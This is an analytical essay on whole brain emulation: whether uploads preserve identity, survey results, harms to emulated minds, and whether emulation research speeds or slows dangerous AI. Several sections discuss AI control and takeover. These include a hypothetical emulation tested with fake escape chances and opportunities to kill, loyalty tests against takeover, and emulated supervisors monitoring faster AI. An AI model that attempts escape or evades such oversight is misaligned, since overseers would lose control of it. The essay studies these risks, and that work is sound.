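A conscious emulation could still be a different person from the one who was uploaded. If a man has a twin identical down to the molecule, killing the man still ends his life, however well the twin does. Chalmers gives one argument that an upload would be the same person and one that it would not, both using a man called Dave.

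Suppose a nondestructive scan leaves both the original, BioDave, and an emulation, DigiDave. BioDave seems to be Dave, who keeps his possessions and friends, while DigiDave seems to be a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave while the original lives, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn him into Dave, so Dave dies in destructive uploading.

Suppose that surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any single month's replacement kills him, and harder still if the steps are smaller. If losing one neuron could kill someone, ordinary cell death might be killing people already. So Dave survives, and if he can survive a replacement that takes years, he should also survive one that takes hours or seconds. It is not obvious why an instant replacement would be different.

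The two arguments cannot both be sound. Someone who thinks Dave survives destructive uploading can say that a nondestructive scan splits him, and he continues as both BioDave and DigiDave. That fits Parfit's view that continuity is what matters, even though two different people cannot both be identical to Dave. Someone who thinks Dave dies can say that preserving identity requires the intermediate stages. A ship may remain the same ship while its crew replaces every plank, but a duplicate built from scratch is a different ship.

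Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking they would survive destructive uploading too, but he would hesitate to undergo it. Yet engineers are working towards the destructive method.

### The case that uploading copies a description

In *The myth of mind uploading* (Flux, 2026), also published as *The Cyborg Myth*, Johannes Jaeger puts the chance of anyone reaching immortality through uploading at "basically zero". He accepts that engineers might overcome the technical obstacles, but objects that supporters describe the brain as symbols and rules and then treat that description as the mind. He considers the replacement argument a version of the ancient puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one. A ship is a machine with a limited number of separate parts, so a new plank of the same shape does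 the same job. Jaeger has a very different picture of people, which his subtitle summarizes as "Minds are what bodies do".

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's website, reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of computation. It argues that symbolic computation does not exist in physics by itself. A chip contains continuously varying voltages, for example, and someone has to decide which count as 0 and which as 1. On this view, computation already depends on a mind that has experiences, so it cannot create one.

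Two other critics question whether a person would survive uploading. Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, argues that consciousness depends on the particular physical system that produces it. If an upload is unconscious, its continued existence is worth nothing to the original person, and if it is conscious, its consciousness is not the original person's. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that a mind could be uploaded only if it were an abstract object, like the text of a novel, which can have many copies. On the leading theories of personal identity, however, a mind is one particular thing, like a single printed book.

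Much of this dispute is about whether a simulated brain would be conscious. A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, but a simulated calculator does add, and Chalmers thinks consciousness is like calculation in this respect. No known experiment could settle the question. Jaeger objects that functionalism is untestable even in principle, but if so, its denial is untestable too, which makes it hard to justify giving functionalism a probability near zero.

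The argument about voltages has a similar weakness. The currents in a chip affect one another whether or not anyone labels them, and a functionalist may say that this causal pattern is enough for consciousness. But the causal pattern in an ordinary computer is quite unlike a brain's. The thought experiment can give each neuron its own circuit, whereas an emulation on graphics processors would pass the numbers for billions of synapses through the same arithmetic units. Someone could therefore believe that a brain of silicon neurons would be conscious and still doubt that a software emulation would be.

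Jaeger's comparison with planks works better against perfect replacement than against conscious software in general. Neurons grow, prune their connections and release chemicals outside their synapses, so they are much less separable than planks. A functionalist could answer that a good enough replacement would copy those effects too.

If the critics are right and engineers can still build emulations that behave convincingly, uploading is more dangerous. People could also make an irreversible choice before the relevant science exists. Kent's *Replication Ethics* (2019) compares personal identity with fatherhood. Before genetics, people could reasonably have thought that being a child's father meant only acting and being accepted as one. The discovery of DNA revealed a further fact that many people care about. A future science of consciousness might reveal a similar fact about identity, too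 late for anyone who had already undergone destructive uploading.

### What practitioners said in 2025

Biostasis is the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who work or have worked in the field. Of the 46 people invited, 22 responded between April and June 2025. One question was whether a whole brain emulation "done optimally" would be a way of reviving the respondent.

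| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would be revival, with continuity of experience | 13 |
| Lean towards revival | 3 |
| Unsure | 1 |
| Lean against revival | 1 |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not be revival | 4 |

Of the 22 respondents, 73 percent at least leaned towards survival and 23 percent at least leaned against it. Even if they had been a random sample of practitioners, the true share who expected survival could have been anywhere from about half to nearly nine in ten. But the organisers found them through their own contacts and among the speakers at a biostasis conference. People who doubt that revival is possible seldom choose this work. Several of the paper's authors also work for or help run organisations that preserve brains or bodies.

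The question also had problems. Respondents with no interest in biostasis for themselves could answer as they imagined a particular customer would, so some answers may be guesses about other people. "Mostly" and "fully" were a single option, grouping people who have serious doubts with people who have none. Respondents were also not asked whether they would choose to be uploaded, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that someone can expect to survive uploading and still think it undesirable.

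Other groups are less optimistic. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of cryonicists, who favour preserving bodies at very low temperatures, thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. They also cite a later survey that asked philosophers the 2009 question about a body-copying machine again. In the later survey, 40 percent called the result death and 35 percent survival, whereas survival had been the more common answer in 2009. Chalmers reports that the 2009 answers depended heavily on what respondents thought a person was. Those with a psychological view of identity favoured survival by 67 percent to 22, while those with a biological view favoured death by 70 to 12.

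One practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would be enthusiastic by definition, while a sceptic's emulation would probably be distressed to learn what it was. The first volunteers would mostly be enthusiasts, so early reports from emulations would be favourable whether or not the volunteers had survived uploading.

### How competition could change people's minds

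People who doubt that they would survive uploading could refuse it, but competition might leave them much worse off if they do. Suppose a woman values the rest of her biological life at 100, and life as an emulation at 120 if she survives in it and 0 if she does not. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she will not survive. Uploading is then worth 0.7 × 120 = 84 to her, so she refuses. If cheap emulated workers take her job and her standard of living falls until biological life is worth only 70, she uploads, even though she still thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she will not survive.

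Her gamble is more dangerous when many people take it together. If a million people each ran a separate 30 percent risk of death, about 300,000 would die. But if one emulation is unconscious, others of the same kind probably are too. So if a million people uploaded at those odds, there would be a 30 percent chance that all of them would die. Asking more emulations how they felt would not reduce the risk, since all their reports would depend on the same untested assumption.

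This pressure has limits. Early emulations would cost far too much to undercut human workers. Even after a large fall in price, uploading might not get most people a job, because they would have to compete with the many copies of the best workers in Hanson's emulation economy. People with savings, rare skills or a fatal illness would have better reasons to upload.

Speed could also pressure a wider group to upload. If courts, markets and friends all worked several times faster than biological people, anyone who remained biological would struggle to take part in public life. Chalmers expects that people who want to match the speed of machines will eventually have to leave their biological brains behind. If gradual uploading were available, he would happily choose it over an increasingly slow biological life.

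Human extinction through voluntary uploading still seems unlikely, because some communities would refuse on religious or other grounds. If 1 percent of today's population refused, about 80 million people would remain, easily enough for the species to survive. They would be in danger if emulations later took their land or property, or if a government made uploading compulsory. Mass death is easier to imagine, since it would only require many people to upload in the mistaken belief that they would survive the procedure.

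### Harm to conscious emulations

If emulations are conscious and people survive in them, uploading avoids mass death but creates another danger. An emulation cannot leave or defend itself unless the computer's owner allows it to. McKenzie and colleagues note that someone who expects to become an emulation has more reason to worry about who will control the computer.

Harm could begin with engineering mistakes. Anders Sandberg, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, warns that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations whom their makers would have a duty to look after. He considers the suffering of a human emulation as bad as that of any other human. In a passage quoted by BioEdge, he argues that it would be wrong to switch off an emulation if it would be wrong to switch off a biological person in the same condition. Laboratories could end up with many emulated patients who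 need a lot of computing power and have no realistic chance of a cure. Pausing them would stop their distress, but it is unclear whether someone paused indefinitely is any better off than someone dead.

Animals would probably face these problems first, because engineers would practise on animal brains before emulating human ones. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. An experiment that would be cruel to a mouse would then need the same justification when done to an emulated mouse, even though nobody could prove that the emulation felt anything.

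Copying could make the harm much larger. Samuelsson (2019) points out that the number of biological creatures is limited, and that they seem to go numb or die beyond a certain amount of suffering. Artificial minds have neither limit, although computing power does restrict how many can run. Mistreating the roughly 2,000 emulations that could run on the AI chips forecast for the end of 2026 would be a serious crime, but not a civilisation-scale catastrophe. That would require far more chips, or emulations that each need far less computing power.

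Whether deletion is a harm depends on what counts as survival. McKenzie and colleagues report that some supporters of emulation think a copy immediately becomes a distinct person, whose deletion is death. On that view, if a million emulated workers each started a fresh copy every morning and deleted it in the evening, there would be 365 million deaths a year, about six times the current worldwide total. Other supporters think identity consists mainly of memories, so deletion may be acceptable if the memories survive elsewhere. Each deletion would then destroy only one day of memories.

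Kent asks whether living the same life many times is worth more than living it once. It is similarly unclear whether running an identical hour of pain a million times is a million times as bad as running it once. Kent's question concerns exact repeats, in which the person, the surroundings and any random numbers are the same. Most emulated workers would do different jobs and have different experiences, so counting each one separately seems right. Exact repeats would be most likely in testing, where engineers might run one saved emulation through the same situation repeatedly.

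### The conflict between safety and good treatment

Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that making such minds safe could easily involve abusing them. They imagine that in 2080 a company called OpenMind creates Emma, a composite emulation based on scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind is incoherent at first, and she can think clearly only after the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error.

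OpenMind then tests whether she is dangerous. It tricks her into believing she has escaped into the real world, and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They make her feel stress or fear whenever she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. They put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals change. For office work, they restore her to a state in which she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday.

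One phase of this lasts about 10 million years for Emma but just under two calendar years. Running it would take about 2,500 times the stock of AI chips forecast for the end of 2026, based on computing needs estimated that year. In a later phase, many copies of her live through a combined total of about 10 billion years, roughly as much experience as everyone alive today has in 15 months. The company then sells her widely, with special editions for armies and totalitarian governments.

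Bradley and Saad do not predict this. They use Emma to illustrate ten wrongs that developers could easily commit, including systematic deception, brainwashing and wrongful destruction. Several of these wrongs closely resemble the loyalty tests that Shulman recommends as a precaution against a takeover, and making those tests honest would be kinder to the emulations but would reveal less about their loyalty.

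Consent might ease the conflict, since a volunteer could agree before scanning to certain tests, limits on pain and a guaranteed retirement for each copy. But an operator could reset an emulation to a moment before it changed its mind, so it might not be able to walk out as a human research subject can. Consent would mean little unless someone outside the company could inspect the computers and stop the work. Chomanski also looks for ways to make emulated minds less vulnerable, and considers animal emulations separately. Bradley and Saad accept that ethical methods may be possible, but think developers should delay creating such minds until they have solved these problems. A country that ignored such a delay could gain an advantage, as it could by ignoring a ban on mass deletion.

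### Which outcomes are existential

Several of the disasters above would be catastrophic without being existential in Bostrom's sense, because humanity would keep its long-term prospects.

| Outcome | Existential under Bostrom's definition? |
|---|---|
| Everyone uploads and no emulation is conscious | Yes, because nobody is left to have a future |
| Everyone uploads and the emulations are conscious, but are new people | Probably not, if they keep humanity's prospects |
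| Half of humanity uploads and dies | Not if the survivors can recover |
| Billions of emulations suffer for a century and are then freed | No, because the loss is temporary |
| Most future minds live in permanent misery or slavery | Yes |

The first row needs some interpretation, because unconscious emulations would still act intelligently and might build cities and explore space. If a future is valuable only when someone experiences it, humanity's potential would be lost despite these achievements. Someone who valued the achievements themselves might think that part of that potential had survived.

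In the second row, about eight billion people would die, yet humanity might lose none of its long-term potential. This would be among the worst events in history for the people who uploaded, but Bostrom defines existential risk by what happens to intelligent life as a whole. Whether emulations are conscious therefore matters more to existential risk than whether they are the same people as those who uploaded.

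Suffering becomes an existential catastrophe if it is both widespread and permanent. Slave-owning societies have changed partly because rulers died and enslaved people resisted. Emulated rulers would not age, and an owner could reset rebellious workers to an obedient state, so an emulated slave society might lack both causes of change.

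## Whether research on emulation raises or lowers the risk from AI

Some researchers accept that emulation is dangerous but still hope for it, because they think AI built from scratch would be worse. Others fear that attempts to build emulations would mostly teach engineers how to build dangerous AI sooner. Both could be right, because a finished emulation might make people safer even if the research leading up to it did not.

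### Emulated researchers as builders of safe AI

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argues that research on emulation lowers the risk from AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the mental work people do. Salamon expects it to change the world very quickly, since people could copy it, run it on faster chips and set it to work on improving itself. She thinks most ways of changing the world on that scale would kill everyone. Emulations would have many of the same powers, but people would have a much better idea of what the emulations wanted.

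She does not expect a world of emulations to last. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so emulation would lead either to AGI or to a permanent end to AGI research. The outcomes she considers stable are extinction, totalitarian rule, and a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself until it far surpasses people. She thinks emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome.

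Salamon's main reason is that emulation could give developers more time to make AI safe. Developers in an arms race may skip safety work for fear of coming second. But if a developer had a four-year lead in emulation, like the American lead with the atomic bomb, and could run its researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design a safe AI.

Computers in 2026 could not run emulations nearly that fast. At about five times human speed, the same four-year lead would give each emulated researcher 20 years to work. A developer using 1 percent of the AI chips forecast for the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulations, which would do 20 × 5 × 4 = 400 researcher-years of work before its rivals caught up, as much as a hundred human scientists could do in the same time. The argument that emulation would lower the risk from AI therefore depends on a large hardware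 surplus, which would also make a takeover or a preventive war more likely.

Salamon sees another advantage in emulations, which is that they would speed up along with the AI they supervise. She cites Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. When chips double in speed, an experimental AI can learn twice as fast, so its human supervisors have half as much time to notice a problem. Emulated supervisors would also think twice as fast, so the AI would seem no quicker to them than before. Developers could also test and reset the supervisors, as Shulman proposed, and give them narrow roles, though Salamon acknowledges that moral objections might prevent this. Even with these measures, the emulations might not stay trustworthy.

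Emulation would speed up careless research as well as careful research. Suppose a safe AI takes 1,000 researcher-years to design, an unsafe one takes 100, and a separate team of ten works on each. The safe AI would take 100 years and the unsafe one 10. If both teams were replaced by emulations running at five times human speed, those times would fall to 20 years and 2 years, and the unsafe AI would still come first. The safe AI would come first only if its team had more than ten times the research capacity of the other.

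*What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of a 2011 workshop on AI strategy, includes a disagreement about whether a careful group could get that far ahead. One contributor thought a race to emulation would be fairer than a race to AGI, because a small lead might be enough. The same contributor thought the winner would have no urgent need for AGI and could take time to think. Another doubted that a safety-minded group would control more emulations than all its competitors combined, and thought the winner might rush ahead out of stupidity.

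Emulations have two other proposed uses in making AI safe. Engineers could gradually increase an emulation's intelligence until it became a superintelligence with human values, or study an emulation as a working example of those values. The 2026 memo that estimated computing needs gives reasons to doubt both. Small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, so a huge increase in intelligence might do so too, and engineers could probably follow such changes more easily in an AI they had designed. Engineers can also learn about human values without destroying a brain, by interviewing people or using language models trained on human writing. These objections are persuasive if engineers learn to understand and control ordinary AI. If they cannot, a faithful copy of a decent person might be the safest advanced mind available.

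### Two dangerous transitions

Bostrom examined the protective case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he considers three supposed advantages of emulation and doubts each of them:

- **Predictability.** People know how humans behave, but they know much less about how a modified emulation would behave. Engineers could also design an AI to be easy to understand.
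- **Human values.** Copying someone's values might require a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to work. Humans are also often unkind, so their nature may not be a good model.
- **A slower transition.** It is unclear why emulation would arrive more gradually than AI. A gradual change would give people more time to respond, but it would also make it more likely that many competing powers emerged.

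Bostrom also objects that emulation would probably not replace the transition to AI. Humanity would have to survive two transitions, first to emulations and later to AI that surpassed them. Emulations might make the second transition less dangerous. They would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have a smaller advantage over them, and the group that led in emulation might face little competition in building AI. He concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the overall effect is unclear once the second is included.

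Suppose that building AI directly carries a 30 percent risk of existential catastrophe, and that the arrival of emulations carries a 10 percent risk. Developing emulations first is then safer only if it reduces the later risk from AI to below about 22 percent. At that level, the chance of surviving both transitions is 0.9 × 0.78, or about 70 percent, the same as the chance of surviving AI built directly. If emulations cut the risk from AI to 15 percent, the total risk would be 23.5 percent, but if they cut it only to 25 percent, the total would be 32.5 percent, which is higher than the risk without them.

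If the outlook for AI is already very bad, emulation doesn't have to improve it as much to offset its own risk. The participants in the 2011 workshop put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 percent if AI built from scratch came first. With the same 10 percent risk from emulation, emulated researchers would only have to raise that chance to about 16 percent. This fits Bostrom's view that promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who is pessimistic about people learning to control AI. He also thinks it makes more sense if emulation and AI are likely to arrive at about the same time, because a push could then change which came first.

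But a push for emulation might produce something else. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing a brain, and Bostrom considers it an especially dangerous kind of AI. Suppose it carries a 40 percent risk, and let *f* be the chance that an emulation effort produces it before producing an emulation. If emulation first would carry a total risk of 23.5 percent, the risk from making the effort is

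0.40 × *f* + 0.235 × (1 − *f*)

This exceeds the original 30 percent if *f* is more than about 39 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why someone who would welcome a finished emulation might still oppose trying to build one.

### Early estimates that brain-like AI would come first

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) expected early emulations to be distorted, vaguely human minds. Even before that stage, he wrote, emulation research would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI". He would rather that engineers worked out AI from mathematical principles. Someone who copies parts of the brain might build a powerful AI without understanding it, just as a student can pass an exam by copying a classmate's answers.

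*From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reader's notes, quotes a similar passage from Bostrom's book. He thinks AI is fairly likely to arrive before emulation even if emulation research goes quickly, because engineers could build neuromorphic AI from partial emulations. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of an earlier chapter, notes that such an AI might be very unlike a human if it were based on only a few insights about the brain.

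Participants in the 2011 workshop, a two-day event held by the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), reached the same conclusion. They expected neuromorphic AI to precede emulation, and their best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation technology. The deciding reason was that faster progress on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner and leave less time to prepare. The workshop's report acknowledges many shortcomings in how these opinions were gathered. The participants were a small group already worried about AI, and they made their guesses before most of the advances behind today's systems.

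One reader of the workshop's report thought that being able to emulate neurons would not bring engineers much closer to neuromorphic AI, because they would still have to work out how to combine the neurons into a mind, as they do with transistors. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for intelligence, that the brain shows how to arrange them, and that engineers could emulate its simpler parts first. The 2024 fruit fly model gives the reply some support, but it reproduces only short reflexes, which are of little use to an AI developer.

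Supporters of emulation have been more hopeful. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports on a workshop held by the Carboncopies Foundation, an organisation that works towards emulation. Its founder, Randal Koene, said the research might reveal insights that made superintelligent AI possible, but he and Sandberg concluded that it might not help AI much. To emulate a brain, engineers have to reproduce what neurons do at a low level, and they may not need to know why this produces intelligence.

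That argument is weaker if engineers have to simplify the brain before they can run it. The world's computers fall far short of the highest 2008 estimate of the computing power needed, so engineers would have to work out which details they could omit, and would learn something about how the brain computes in the process. Wiley, who was on the Carboncopies board, judged it unclear whether emulation would play a significant role in AI research.

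Two other speakers doubted that emulation was a good answer to AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, said that using emulation to keep up with AI was like helping horses compete with cars. He also worried about highly capable emulations that were not quite human, especially if giving up some of their humanity brought an advantage. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought that emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and that engineers should design such AI instead.

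### The case that the research is harmful by default

A 2026 essay gives the fullest argument against emulation research. Its author thinks a faithful emulation would be risky but probably worth having, given the danger from AI, and objects only to what researchers would produce on the way there. The argument runs:

1. Researchers will be able to build partial emulations well before they can emulate a whole brain.
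2. AI developers can take these partial emulations, or the methods behind them, and use them to make AI more capable.
3. Researchers who fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning will make their emulations more capable without making them much more human.
4. A project that tries to keep its discoveries secret will probably leak.
5. So the research raises the risk from AI until it almost fully succeeds, and most projects will not get that far.

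The essay uses "partial emulation" broadly. A model of one neuron that stayed accurate for weeks would count, even though it could not think. Researchers make progress on scanners, cell types, species and timescales at different rates, and some problems are much easier than others. They already model fast electrical signals far better than the slow chemical changes involved in long-term memory.

Existing models of worms, flies and mouse cortex suggest that emulation research will produce useful knowledge gradually, even if the first complete emulation arrives suddenly. A contributor to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares emulation to picking the lock on a store of an advanced civilisation's technology. Years of practice with locks would produce none of that technology, and then the thief would suddenly have all of it. Sandberg's model also allows for a sudden advance when neuroscience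 is the last step to succeed. But emulation researchers test their models on pieces of brain, so they learn about the brain as they work, while a thief can practise on locks without learning anything about what is behind them.

AI developers could use an incomplete model because they do not need the result to resemble anyone. They also have the money, chips and staff to try new ideas. Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists has said the company wants to collect brain data at several scales to help discover the brain's core algorithm. The funding is good evidence that investors think such knowledge could be valuable, but not that the company will find it. The essay's author thinks AI has borrowed little from the brain so far because neuroscientists have not yet learned enough to offer more.

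Machine learning could make partial emulations more dangerous. Zanichelli and colleagues want to train models on small animals to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, then use those models to fill in what nobody can record in larger brains. Research groups have already set some of the parameters in fly models by training them to perform a task or match behaviour. As with the worm model, training finds values that work, but they may not be the ones the brain uses.

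An emulation completed this way might behave like the original person for 30 seconds and then gradually become someone else as its artificial learning rules changed its connections. Its makers could easily measure whether it was getting better at its job, but not whether it was still human in the ways that mattered. If they trained it mainly for usefulness, they would turn a partial emulation of a human into a more powerful and less human AI, and show other developers how to do the same.

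A project might try to avoid this by copying a brain without studying how it works. But any method that could copy a whole brain could copy a small piece of cortex earlier, and AI developers could experiment on that piece. A project could also emulate only fast electrical signals and leave out the slower changes involved in learning. That would reveal less, but the essay's author thinks an emulation that could not learn would be about as useful as a language model. The rules that govern long-term learning would make an emulation valuable, and they are also what AI developers would most want to know.

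The remaining option is a single project large enough to produce a human emulation and secret enough to share nothing before then. People have proposed ambitious programmes, including the one that Sandberg and others discuss in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. The essay expresses doubt that any project could keep its secrets until the work was done. Staff would leave and take their knowledge with them, and news that a method worked would encourage others to look for it. The Manhattan Project finished first despite its spies, and an emulation project could also survive a leak, as long as the leaked knowledge was of little use to AI developers until the project had finished.

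### How close to success a project would have to come

An emulation project that yields no knowledge does no harm, and one that is completed might greatly reduce the risk from AI. The essay's author thinks that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would be bad, because AI developers would gain something useful before anyone had a faithful emulation to help control the resulting AI.

In the earlier example, the risk was 30 percent without the project, 23.5 percent if it produced an emulation and 40 percent if it produced neuromorphic AI. If a project makes real progress but has only a 10 percent chance of reaching emulation first, the total risk is 0.1 × 23.5 + 0.9 × 40, or about 38 percent. Doubling the project's chance of success would reduce this only to about 37 percent. The project would make people safer only if its chance of success were above about 61 percent.

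But that result depends heavily on how much harm partial progress does. If partial progress raised the risk from AI from 30 to 31 percent instead of 40, a project would need only about a 13 percent chance of success. If it did not raise the risk at all, even a very small chance would be enough. The essay gives good reasons to expect some harm, but it does not establish how much.

The essay also describes a case in which racing to emulation could make sense. If Flourish or another group had already discovered the brain's learning methods but not yet used them to build a dangerous AI, an emulation project would reveal little about those methods that wasn't already known.

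### AI safety research as a precedent

The essay compares emulation research with AI safety research. Many people who wanted to make AI safe studied the technologies likely to lead to AGI and published their findings. The essay argues that they have made AI more capable but have not learned how to make AGI safe.

The best example is learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on AI safety, showed that an AI could learn a task from people's choices between pairs of its attempts. OpenAI later used this method to make language models follow instructions. In tests it reported in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then used the method for ChatGPT, whose success drew a great deal of money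 into AI.

This supports the claim that safety research can speed up AI, but it is weaker evidence that the research did more harm than good. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, so someone would probably have found a similar method before long. Developers also use human feedback to train models to refuse dangerous requests.

Concern about safety has also sped up AI by leading people to start companies. The founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic cited the dangers of AI as a reason for starting them, and the two companies now compete to build the most capable systems. An emulation company could also end up speeding up AI if its investors got tired of waiting for a human emulation and asked for a product to sell. This could happen even if no single scientific result was dangerous when it was published.

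Other safety research has had no obvious effect on AI's abilities. The essay's author once co-wrote a theoretical paper on how an ideal reasoner would assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, and now thinks publishing it was probably a mistake, though its method is far too slow for practical use. A contributor to *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of rational choice, because it seemed to help unsafe AI as much as safe AI. The language models that companies built in the following decade drew very little on that kind of work. Anyone who remembers only the example of human feedback will therefore overestimate how often safety research speeds up AI.

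The comparison also has a limit, because a discovery about neurons would have to be adapted to work on computer chips before companies could use it. Safety researchers often work on the same kinds of system that companies sell, so companies can adopt their results at once. Adapting a discovery about neurons might still be worth the trouble, because people learn language from far fewer words than language models do.

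### Whether a connectome would help AI developers

One AI safety researcher who replied to the essay agrees that a project able to create a faithful human emulation would produce dangerous knowledge before it succeeded, but makes an exception for mapping the brain's connections. The researcher thinks that the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, and that AI developers would benefit most from knowing how that method discovers something new. A connectome, which maps the brain's connections at one moment, could at best reveal what an animal had already learned, and language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge.

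Neuroscientists have also published a great deal about small pieces of cortex, including the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. If the cortex is as uniform as this researcher thinks, mapping the rest would mostly reveal more of the same.

A connectome could help with safety. Outside the cortex, a few thousand distinct groups of neurons drive innate feelings such as loneliness and perhaps compassion. Scientists closely study about ten of these groups each year, so studying 3,000 would take 300 years. A connectome could show which ones to study first. If engineers understood why people care about each other, they might be able to give an AI similar motives. Nobody needs that knowledge to build AGI, so AI companies are unlikely to discover it in their ordinary work.

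The essay's author accepts that a connectome alone would not produce an emulation, but is unsure whether it would help AI, because differences between human and mouse cortex might give developers new ideas. The author also suspects that research which avoids the core of how intelligence works is harmless but, for the same reason, will not make intelligent machines safe. People who fund research have often been unable to tell which projects would speed up AI, so the author would be wary of any project that promised to improve safety a lot while speeding up AI only a little.

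The two also disagree about how much it is worth to delay AGI. The essayist wants to delay it as long as possible. The other researcher expects someone to build it eventually, and so would accept a small risk of bringing it forward if the research taught something important about making it safe.

The snapshot argument works well for a plain wiring diagram but less well for scans that also label proteins at each synapse, because some of those proteins help change the synapse. Scanning many animals at different stages of learning would reveal even more about how synapses change. A project to build a useful emulation would also have to discover the rules for long-term change, so the argument is a much better defense of connectomics than of emulation research as a whole.

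### The estimate that $100 million would speed up AI by a day

The 2026 memo gives a number for the harm. If someone spent $100 million on emulation before AGI arrived, AGI would come about a day sooner. The calculation, which is in an appendix that Claude mostly wrote, comes down to

years saved = F × ($100 million / N)

F is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, and N is the world's annual spending on neuroscience relevant to how the brain computes. The formula does not include the number of years until AGI because two effects cancel out. Over a longer period, neuroscience would contribute more to AI in total, but $100 million would be a smaller share of what the field had spent.

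| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress from neuroscience | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| How much sooner AGI arrives | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The figure for AI progress rests partly on a list of 20 major ideas in deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Neuroscience was a direct source of two of them, neural networks and the convolutional networks used for images. It had a weak connection to five and none to the other thirteen, which include the transformer design used in language models. Spending on relevant neuroscience is also only about 2 percent of spending on AI research and development. The memo's author argues that if neuroscience were much more useful than this share suggests, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding more of it. Flourish's $500 million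 does not weaken this argument, since it is at most half a percent of the $100 billion to $200 billion that the author estimates AI developers spend on research each year.

The author thinks neuroscience will most likely contribute nothing, but settles on 3 percent to allow for the chance of a larger contribution. The high figure of 10 percent assumes a 20 percent chance each decade of a discovery that saves AI developers five years, which is an expected saving of one year per decade.

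The spending figures are inconsistent. The table assumes that the world spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on relevant neuroscience, but the same appendix elsewhere gives $2 billion to $4 billion, and the main text gives about $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience. With the central value of 3 percent, these figures give a range of 0.3 to 2.2 days. The inconsistency does not change the conclusion, because a result of two days is hardly worse than a result of one day.

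A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes a dollar spent on emulation is no more useful to AI than an average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. By the memo's figures, $100 million would pay for about a million experiments in which scientists grow a neuron, stimulate it, preserve it and measure its molecules to learn how it changes. If every type of neuron follows its own fairly simple rules, a million experiments might be enough to work them out. The same money could instead buy microscopes that would be almost useless to AI developers.

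A small chance of a major discovery would therefore change the answer. If spending $100 million had a 1 in 2,400 chance of producing a discovery that brought AGI forward by five years, that would add about 0.8 days to the estimate, doubling it. A 1 percent chance would add 18 days. AI's past borrowing from neuroscience is a poor guide to that probability, because nobody yet knows the brain's rules for long-term learning.

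The estimate is also for a much smaller project than the one the essay warns against. According to Schons, the first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars. The memo's formula implies that spending $10 billion would bring AGI forward by 77 days with the central figures and by a year with the high ones. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that a project is small compared with the rest of neuroscience. Still, a $100 million grant could be nearly harmless while a programme large enough to succeed could bring AGI forward by months.

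The memo's author thinks the benefit of a $100 million grant would be small too. It would bring emulation at most about nine days closer, which would help only if emulations proved useful for safety and governments had halted other AI development. The author puts the chance of both at about 1 percent, which makes the expected gain 0.09 days, compared with an expected loss of 0.8 days. On these figures, the grant would do more good than harm only if getting emulation a day earlier during such a halt were worth more than about nine times as much as delaying AGI by a day.

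## The case that emulation will come too late or never

Sceptics reply that emulations will not exist in time to cause most of these dangers. Emulation may prove impossible. If it is possible, AGI will probably arrive first, and emulations may then cost too much for anyone to run many of them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo that estimated computing needs, makes the fullest recent version of this case.

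### Whether emulation is possible at all

Engineers might build an emulation that behaves convincingly whether or not it is conscious, so the relevant doubts are scientific. A dead brain may not preserve everything an emulation needs, or scientists may never learn to interpret what it does preserve.

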